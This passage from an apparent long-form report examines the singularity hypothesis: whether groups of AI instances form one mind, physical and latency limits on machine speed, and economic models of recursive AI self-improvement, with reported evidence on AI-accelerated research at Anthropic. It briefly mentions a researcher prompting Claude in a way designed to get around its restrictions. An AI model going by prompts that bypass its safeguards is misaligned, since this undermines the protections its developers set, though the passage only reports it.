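Researchers can therefore measure whether a group acts as one, and the answer can be a matter of degree. It is much harder to find out whether the group is a single subject of experience, that is, whether it feels like something to be the group. Vinge's phrase "wake up" could mean either.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists hold that consciousness depends entirely on physical things and how they are organised. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and would probably say the same of an intelligent alien whose brain was spread across detachable limbs that communicated by light. Schwitzgebel could find no good materialist reason to count these as conscious but not the United States. Its people exchange huge amounts of information, and the country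 monitors itself, responds to threats and pursues goals. A reader who finds the conclusion absurd can reject materialism or look for a relevant difference that Schwitzgebel missed.

One possible difference comes from integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how far a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, and a group is not conscious if its members are much more integrated than it is. List used the theory in 2018 to argue that group agents probably have no experiences. The theory also implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run, so 1,000 instances sharing a cache would have almost none. Theories that define consciousness by what a system does with information could imply the opposite. Both kinds of theory can predict the same behaviour from the group, so observing the group would not show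 which is right.

Asking the machines does not help much. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Murray Shanahan reports a conversation with Claude that he began with a prompt designed to get around some of its restrictions. Claude described each conversation as bringing a new "me" into existence. When Shanahan suggested that another instance was having a similar conversation in another window, Claude replied that both might be equally valid manifestations of the same AI. Claude's account of itself seems to have changed with the question.

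The singularity hypothesis may not depend on how many conscious subjects a group of machines contains. An intelligence explosion depends on how well machines do research, and Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence entirely by performance. The proof that OpenAI's 10,000 agents found would be equally valid whether they were one subject, 10,000 or none. If a unified consciousness improves thinking, perhaps by making information available throughout a mind, a group without it should perform worse, and ordinary tests could detect that.

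This defence works for the growth of machine intelligence, which only needs instances to share discoveries quickly and in a form that others can build on, even if they don't act as one group. Shared notes may be enough for some problems, and a single mind spread across continents would have its own delays because signals cannot travel faster than light.

The defence does not cover everything that Kurzweil and Vinge predicted. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines. Anyone considering this would want to know whether they would still exist afterwards, and they could not find out by measuring performance. Vinge thought that merging and copying selves would contradict some of our most deeply held ideas of what we are. If human affairs change beyond recognition partly because nobody can say how many people there are, or whether shutting down a copy is a death, then the question about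 subjects, which nobody knows how to test, is part of the hypothesis.

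## How close information processing can come to instantaneous

The singularity hypothesis also includes the claim that machine minds could run at extreme speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. This is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Such a mind would have no better ideas than a person has in an hour of thought, but it would fit many more of those hours into a day.

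Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind does, so a mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as ours lives through 1,000 subjective years each calendar year.

| Speed-up | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one clock day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years |
| 1 million | 32 seconds | 2,700 years |

The usual argument for a speedup as high as a millionfold compares brains with electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second at most, and light is 2.5 million times faster. The figure is a guess about what a brain made of faster parts could do, and nobody has built one.

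Processing can't be literally instantaneous, because a computation has to change the state of something physical and every such change takes time. It can be effectively instantaneous only relative to a task, when speeding it up further would make no noticeable difference to that task. A program that answers in a millisecond is effectively instantaneous for someone in a conversation, who needs about a fifth of a second to react. The same program would be far too slow to direct data inside a processor, which goes through about three million cycles in a millisecond.

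### What physics allows

Four physical limits matter most. In the table, d is distance, c the speed of light, E energy, ħ the reduced Planck constant, k Boltzmann's constant, T temperature and R radius.

| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | time ≥ d/c | A signal needs at least 3.3 nanoseconds to travel one metre |
| Margolus–Levitin bound | operations per second ≤ 2E/(πħ) | One kilogram of matter can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
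| Landauer's principle | energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bekenstein bound | bits stored ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | One kilogram in a one-litre sphere can store at most 1.6 × 10⁴² |

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly different state. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer's energy limits its speed. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the bound to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre laptop. The limit on the laptop's total operations per second doesn't depend on its design, because spreading the energy over more components makes each one slower.

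Lloyd's figure assumes that the laptop turns its entire mass into energy, and he did not expect anyone to build it. Its memory would resemble "a little piece of the Big Bang". Removing its errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He estimated that ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit for the original laptop by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

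Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the heat a computer produces, not on the time it takes. It applies only when the computer destroys information, for example by resetting a bit to 0 whatever it was before. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation without destroying information, so in principle there is no minimum energy for computing. In practice, a computer has to correct errors, and erasing them produces heat.

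None of these limits rules out a million-fold speed-up. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. On the higher estimate, a brain running a million times as fast would need 10²² operations a second, a billionth of a billionth of Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. If each operation erased one bit at Landauer's minimum energy, the machine would use about 30 watts. With present technology, the same speed would take five million Nvidia H100 chips even if they ran at their theoretical peak, and together they would use about 3.5 gigawatts.

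### Speed against size

The speed of light is a harder limit to overcome, because it stays the same however fast a mind runs. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the far side. A person wouldn't notice that delay, but a mind running a million times faster would experience it as about 18.5 hours, and would wait 37 hours for the answer to a question.

Suppose the parts of a mind running at human speed need to exchange signals within 10 milliseconds. If the mind runs a million times as fast and works in the same way, its parts must exchange signals within 10 nanoseconds. Light travels about 3 metres in that time, so the mind has to fit within about 3 metres, or half that if each part has to wait for a reply.

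| Speed-up | Longest delay allowed | Greatest distance between parts | Subjective time for a signal to reach the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 0.07 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 3 km | 67 seconds |
| 1 million | 10 nanoseconds | 3 m | 18.5 hours |
| 1 billion | 10 picoseconds | 3 mm | 2.1 years |

Making a mind ten times faster therefore shrinks the space available to it a thousandfold and raises the number of operations it must perform each second tenfold. Heat soon becomes a problem. If engineers could pack five million H100s into a sphere 3 metres across, its surface would have to give off about twice as much heat per square metre as the Sun's. A mind that fast would need far more efficient hardware.

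Lloyd found the same conflict in an extreme case. In the time light takes to cross his one-litre laptop, each bit can flip about ten billion times. Distant parts would therefore do a great deal of work before they could exchange signals, which suits parallel tasks but not a long chain of reasoning that draws on the whole memory. Compressing the laptop would shorten the delay. In the limit it would become a black hole, and a signal could cross it in about the time of a single operation, but its memory would fall from about 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶, or around 5,000 terabytes. Lloyd noted that no known technology could achieve such compression.

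A planet-sized machine could still contain many fast minds. They would communicate much as people once did by letter, with each mind doing days' worth of thinking between a question and its answer. Whether they could count as one mind depends on how "mind" is defined, but any thought that needed all of them would be slow by their own standards.

### How fast models run today

Practical limits take effect long before the physical ones. A language model writes one token at a time, so its output speed is a rough guide to its subjective time. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model's speed as 55 to 69 tokens a second, depending on its settings. The newer Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

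Specialised hardware is faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* announced in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could produce up to 750 tokens a second on chips made by Cerebras. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 tokens a second for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, nearly seven times the speed of the next-fastest service, which used ordinary AI chips. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) reports the highest speed, 17,000 tokens a second, but for a much weaker model, a small one from 2024 running on hardware that a start-up built specifically for it.

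The comparison with speech in the next table assumes that people speak 150 words a minute and that a token is three quarters of a word.

| Model | Tokens per second | Compared with human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 19 times as fast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 294 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas hardware | 17,000 | 5,100 times |

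These ratios probably overstate the speed-up in thinking. People think faster than they talk, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance.

Adding chips helps only up to a point, as Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows. To produce each token, the chips have to read all the model's weights from memory, and they cannot start on the next token until they have finished the last. Dividing the weights among n chips makes the reading faster. But the chips must also combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model, which takes longer when there are more of them. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token is:

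t = 2A(√n − 1) + M/n

M is the time one chip would need to read all the weights. A is the number of times per token that the chips combine their results, multiplied by the delay between neighbouring chips. For Meta's Llama 3 70B on H100 chips, M is about 42 milliseconds. The model has 80 layers, the chips combine results four times in each, and the delay is about a microsecond, so A is 0.32 milliseconds. Eight chips then produce 156 tokens a second, 26 chips produce 236, and 100 chips produce only 162. Adding more of the same chips beyond 26 makes the model slower. If the model were redesigned to run the two halves of each layer side by side, the chips would combine results half as often, and the top speed would rise to about 360 tokens a second.

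### Delay in large training runs

Training has a similar limit. Thousands of chips can share the work of each step, but the steps have to follow one another, and so do the layers within a step. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* uses the term "latency wall" for the speed limit that results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated the largest run that could finish in three months with any number of chips:

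1. The model has 100 blocks, and each requires four calculations in sequence, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. Each calculation takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months therefore have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
3. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the model trains on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens in total.
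4. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model with about 440 trillion weights. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations.

Training would become less efficient well before the absolute limit. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, some 100 times the largest training run at the time, chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that training runs would reach that level in about three years and the absolute limit in about seven if they kept growing at the same rate.

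The limit on the size of a run is very uncertain because it depends on the square of both the delay and the number of tokens per step. Delays ten times shorter would allow a run 100 times as large. If the number of tokens per step can grow much faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, the limit could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ operations. A run that large would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Cost may well stop developers first, since even 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices.

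Delays already affect ordinary training runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights, on up to 4,096 chips. The chips exchanged many small messages, and the fixed delay on each one added up even when the network had spare capacity. After much tuning, the full cluster ran at about 80% efficiency. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) projects that developers could run each step 1.67 to 3.75 times as fast by using more chips less efficiently, but splitting the work further eventually stops helping.

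Distance increases the delay. *CrossPipe* (2025) puts it at around 10 microseconds over short distances and 30 to 100 milliseconds between regions or continents. Even 30 milliseconds is longer than eight of the minimum steps in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation. Developers have nevertheless trained models over long distances. *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) cites a Chinese project that trained a model with more than 100 billion weights across two cities over 1,500 km apart.

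Such projects can exchange results less often, or keep calculating while messages are on their way. *Agora* (2026), which covers training over the internet, finds that delay is easier to hide in larger models because each step contains more calculation. Filling the wait with calculation makes it possible to train bigger models across long distances, but it does not bring training any closer to instantaneous.

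### Months of training and real-time experiments

Developers also have a reason to let training last for months. Since 2020, according to Epoch AI, the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a mistake. If a run has to end on a certain date, an early start gives it more time but a late start gives it better chips and algorithms. When technology improves at a rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to:

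L·e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L equals 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes g about 1.4 a year and the best run length 8.6 months. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach that length in about May 2027, though the date could be two years earlier or later.

Faster progress would shorten the best run length, to 26 days if g were ten times higher. But to a mind running a million times as fast as ours, that would still be about 71,000 years.

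Experiments also cause delay, though faster models remove some of it. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and the company expects the faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol to allow several rounds in one working day. But faster thinking does not make cells grow faster. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, which is 38 subjective years at a million-fold speed-up. Many human cells take about a day, or 2,700 subjective years.

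Suppose developing a drug takes two months of thought and ten months of laboratory work. At a hundredfold speed-up, the thinking takes about 15 hours. Even infinite speed would save only those 15 hours out of ten months, so for this project thought is already effectively instantaneous. A fast mind could still shorten the laboratory work by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once or replacing some with simulations. Those gains depend on the quality of its ideas and the amount of equipment it has, as well as its speed.

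### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter asked who would notice if machine minds sped up without limit. He imagined a society of software minds in a simulated world that runs on increasingly powerful computers. The minds in this world are the insiders, and the ordinary people watching it are the outsiders.

If the extra power speeds up the entire simulated world, the insiders notice nothing, because everything around them keeps pace with their thoughts. If they can see outside, they see the outside world slow down and eventually stop. In Yudkowsky's doubling argument, the speed of computers doubles every two subjective years. Insiders therefore experience steady progress that continues forever, all within four years of outside time.

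The mathematics shows how both can be right. If s is the speed of the insiders and τ (the Greek letter tau) is their subjective time, steady doubling means:

ds/dτ = k·s

where k is a constant. Since s subjective years pass in each clock year, growth by the outsiders' clock t is:

ds/dt = k·s²

The first equation describes exponential growth, and the second describes hyperbolic growth. They are about the same machines.

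The extra computing power could also be used only to add more insiders, which would make no individual faster or more intelligent. The larger society might invent more and perhaps be more intelligent as a whole, but Hutter saw no clear tendency for larger groups to make more intelligent decisions. If the power instead speeds up the insiders but not their surroundings, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. But they also learn less from their surroundings in each subjective year, and there may be a limit to what thought can do with so little information.

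The outsiders first see the insiders speed up and perhaps become more intelligent. For a while they can record what happens and study it in slow motion, falling further behind. Eventually their recording equipment cannot keep up, and they can measure only overall statistics. The activity may even look random, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. The insiders could slow down to talk to the outsiders, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount. An outsider who kept adding computing power to their brain would gradually become an insider. Hutter thought the outsiders might ultimately regard the whole thing as an interesting physical process, like a black hole seen from a safe distance.

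That distance is safe only if the explosion is directed inward, meaning the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders have to compete with them for resources or flee.

Hutter asked in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if the insiders feel nothing unusual and the outsiders can no longer recognise intelligence in what they see. He concluded that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, and that the answer depends on what intelligence is.

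The claim that insiders would keep seeing a doubling every two subjective years assumes that everything they rely on speeds up as much as they do. The speed of light does not, so unless their computer shrinks, messages between its distant parts take longer and longer in subjective time. The factories that make their new chips are also in the outside world. If a new generation of chips takes six months to manufacture, minds running 1,000 times as fast as ours wait 500 subjective years for it, and the supposed explosion would look to them like centuries of stagnation between upgrades.

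The outsiders are also better placed than Hutter's account suggests, because people can judge the results of a process without following it. They can check a proof by computer, test a drug on patients, or see whether a new machine works. They could also replay a sample of the recordings at human speed. Hutter noted that outsiders could understand such a replay if intelligence has a maximum and people are not far below it, but he doubted that people are that close. If experts could follow the replay, that would suggest the insiders were mainly faster than people. If they could not, the insiders might be more intelligent, or might just know far more after thousands of subjective years.

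A speed explosion would have happened by an outside clock, whatever the minds inside it felt. The outside clock matters because the singularity hypothesis is about changes in human affairs. But those minds would change human affairs only through what reached the outside world, and most of that would have to pass through laboratories, factories and institutions that run on the same outside clock.

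## Whether the combined process accelerates by itself

AI research is less limited by the speed of physical processes than most work is, because its experiments run on computers. It is also where the separate parts of the singularity hypothesis would have to work together. Better algorithms would give a laboratory more capable models and let it run more copies of them. Those copies would pool their findings and work faster than people, and so reach the next improvement sooner.

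But each round also uses up some of the easiest improvements to find. The process speeds up by itself only if better models add more to research than the growing difficulty takes away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stay fixed. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

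### The condition

Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If increasing the number of researchers by 1% leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt the speed at which it improves, and C the capability of the models. Suppose A rises by 1% while people and hardware stay the same. This affects dA/dt in two ways:

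- **Self-feedback.** Past improvements make new ones easier or harder to find, which changes dA/dt by a%.
- **The loop through capabilities.** Better algorithms raise C by q%. Each 1% of extra capability raises dA/dt by p%, so the loop adds p × q%.

Altogether, dA/dt rises by (a + pq)%. But A is now 1% larger, so its percentage growth rate changes by only about (a + pq − 1)%. Growth therefore accelerates if:

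a + pq > 1

The sum a + pq has the same effect as the exponent φ in the general growth equation. If a is 0.5 and pq is 0.6, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling of A takes 7% less time than the last. With the same a and a pq of 0.3, the sum is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% more time than the last.

Machines that can design better machines won't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, even if they do all the research. Good wrote that they "unquestionably" would. In the second example, every generation of machines designs a better one, and after ten doublings their algorithms are 1,024 times as efficient, but the next doubling takes four times as long as the first. An explosion requires a loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, and Good had no estimate of how strong the loop would be or how quickly returns would diminish.

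### Estimating the strength of the loop

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. Let r be the elasticity of dA/dt to research effort, and e the elasticity of research effort to capability. Then p = r × e, and the condition becomes a + r·e·q > 1. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives a product of three terms:

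[r/(1 − a)] × e × q > 1

| Term | What it means | How to measure it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/(1 − a), the return to research | How much algorithms improve in the long run for each 1% of extra effort | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1 |
| e | How much research effort rises with capability | Studies of how much a better model speeds up research as a whole | Almost no evidence |
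| q | How much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency | Slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training compute | 6.5 |

Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady pace. Growing research effort speeds up progress and harder problems slow it down, so a steady pace means the two effects cancel. They cancel only when the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals r/(1 − a), which is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and computing capacity, so the return is about 1.

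The 6.5 means that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index, so a tenfold increase adds 15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The 6.5 figure fits the record reasonably well, since effective compute has grown about tenfold a year and the best index score has risen by 14 points a year.

With these values, the loop reaches the threshold if each additional point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Capability has no natural unit, but this version of the condition doesn't depend on the unit chosen. If Epoch AI had made its points half as large, q would be 13 and each point would need to add only half as much effort, so the product would be the same.

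Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up software engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which puts the loop at 0.6 of the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only one input to research.

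Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, and its result depends heavily on the return to research. They list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The next table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Extra research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|
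| 2.5 times | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.2 |

On the highest estimate, AI research has already crossed the threshold, but faster growth in research effort would raise that threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is half as large, and each point has to add about 31% to reach the threshold.

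Another way to estimate e is to look at laboratory budgets. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much that input matters. Older data suggest that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more instances. If so, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers for one point to add 15% to research effort. No laboratory publishes that share, but it would have to be very large for the loop to run at full strength.

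### What a loop below the threshold does

A loop at 0.6 of the threshold is still powerful. Suppose that new staff and chips alone would make algorithms improve at a rate g₀. Those improvements make the models better at research, which adds another 0.6g₀. That addition brings 0.36g₀ more, and so on. If k is the strength of the loop, the total rate g satisfies:

g = g₀ + k·g, so g = g₀/(1 − k)

The rate g is twice g₀ when k = 0.5, 2.5 times g₀ when k = 0.6, and ten times g₀ when k = 0.9. When k = 1, no steady rate satisfies the equation.

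Below the threshold, this faster growth still depends on growth in outside inputs. If a laboratory stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow. The multiplier also takes several rounds to reach its full effect.

Outside inputs may also become part of the loop, however, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. In 2026 Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors derived a general condition for when several quantities that feed one another in this way accelerate by themselves. They put the elasticities into a matrix and found its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system reinforces itself. A value above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Loops that are too weak alone can exceed this threshold together, though the economic loop works more slowly because someone has to build the chips and power stations.

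### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reached a similar threshold by treating an improvement in AI like an infection. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. His reproduction number for AI research is:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the increase in research productivity that a small gain in capability could bring if nothing got in the way (it is not the a in the previous model). The share of this increase that survives testing, human review and the training of a new model is χ (chi), and the rate at which further progress gets harder is σ (sigma). If a gain could raise productivity by 30%, half of that survives, and progress becomes 20% harder, R is (0.3 × 0.5)/0.2 = 0.75, and the effect of the gain fades over successive rounds.

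Spending more money or hiring more people doesn't change R in Burtsev's basic model, because faster research brings both improvements and harder problems sooner. A laboratory can therefore progress very quickly with R below 1 or slowly with R above 1, so how steeply test scores rise doesn't show whether R is above 1.

The time it takes to develop a new model limits the speed of the loop. Call this delay τ. A gain has to pass through a whole development cycle before it contributes to the next one, and each cycle multiplies it by R. After t years there have been t/τ cycles, so the gain has grown by a factor of:

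R^(t/τ) = e^(t·ln R/τ)

The growth rate can't exceed ln R/τ, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, the limit is about 0.81 a year, so the gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 each year. Instances that think a million times as fast would not raise this limit unless they also shortened the cycle, which includes training runs that can last months.

R can also fall again. Burtsev considers a line of research with a finite limit, where σ rises as capability approaches that limit. In one of his examples, progress x starts at 0, the limit is 1, and σ equals 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and drops to 1 when research has covered a third of the distance. The acceleration then ends unless someone finds a new approach that moves the limit.

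Progress can accelerate across laboratories that learn from each other even if it would not accelerate at any of them alone. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 times as much further gain there in the next round and, through published papers or shared tools, 0.4 times as much at the other. Alone, each laboratory would have a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would shrink each round. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so gains grow by 10% a round. Researchers who measure only one laboratory could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

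### Harder ideas and scarce chips

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth of this kind is unlikely to last. Good ideas get harder to find, so research needs ever more effort for the same progress. A process with many inputs can advance only as fast as the input that is hardest to increase. Real systems also run out of resources, such as energy and materials. He thinks a claim as strong as the singularity hypothesis needs equally strong evidence, and that its supporters have not supplied it.

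Thorstad's evidence that ideas are getting harder to find includes computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a serious problem if the number of researchers is fixed. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. The return to research, measured as doublings of density per doubling of effort, was therefore almost 5. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, as in Solomonoff's model, chip progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

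Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a similar argument about software in 2025. If a laboratory halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, it can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Progress accelerates if doubling the research workforce leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency. They thought the historical data made such acceleration plausible but far from certain.

Their argument depends on more AI researchers producing proportionately more research. The main reason to doubt this is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so faster researchers might just spend more time waiting for results. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory work, and only 10% for final training runs.

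How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as it gets easier to replace one with the other. Suppose labour and experiments each account for half the cost of research at first, and AI then multiplies the labour while the number of chips stays the same.

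| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from data on AI companies. Depending on the version of their model, labour could replace compute easily or hardly at all. Davidson argued the same year that capable AI researchers could get more from a fixed number of chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them more carefully and stopping failures early. This seems partly right, but some improvements may not show up in small experiments.

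There is evidence for that concern. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress in algorithms had helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by A or by training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is fixed at 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs simply because their budgets kept growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that use those chips better.

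Chip supply is not the only limit on the value of running more AI researchers. NanoGPT is a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% they cut from the training time. AI agents found their first savings for much less money, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the part of the loop in which cheaper instances lead to more instances, and so to more research, is currently weak. This is evidence against Eth and Davidson's argument, although the experiment tested only one kind of task, and newer models may outperform the agents it used.

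### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably speed up some parts of its own development much more than others. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and AI can optimise only the calculations that take up 50 of them. Making those calculations ten times as fast shortens the run to 55 hours, and making them infinitely fast shortens it only to 50. Early improvements therefore shorten the run noticeably, but later ones have almost no effect. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can also improve the other part.

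Some improvements also have a ceiling. If chips spend half their time on useful work, better programming can at most double their output. A spurt is most likely in improvements that computers can check easily, such as making a program run faster. Changes to a model's architecture are harder to check but may have more room for improvement.

The loop could accelerate without much effect outside AI research. It needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The rest of the economy depends on broad capabilities. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the last, AI research can accelerate while other work improves at a steady or falling rate. AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics but remain unreliable at running an office.

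Gains in one group of abilities could lead to gains in the other. For instance, a narrow system might discover how to make models learn new jobs from very few examples.

### From lines of code to research progress

Most of the public evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the company's leaders estimate that Claude writes more than 90% of its code if scripts and experimental code are included. The fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is the median estimate from a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

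Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead estimated the gain from the eightfold increase in code per engineer. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and coding and other work can replace each other moderately well, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then eight times as much code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). If coding took only a third of the time, the gain is 2 times. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled researchers' productivity. His model assumes that researchers divide their time optimally and do not use the extra code for less valuable projects. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

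Technical workers outside Anthropic gave lower estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), their median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, although they thought it made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

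METR's staff studied how quickly the models themselves improve, which none of these figures measures. They did so at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

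The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

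METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall speedup is a factor of 1.9, AI alone has raised the rate of progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR thinks other causes contributed more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

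Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

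Anthropic's own published estimate was lower. In August it reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called it plausible in a private version of the report, which METR read, that the company had already passed that point, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July.

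### Does the doubling change the calibration?

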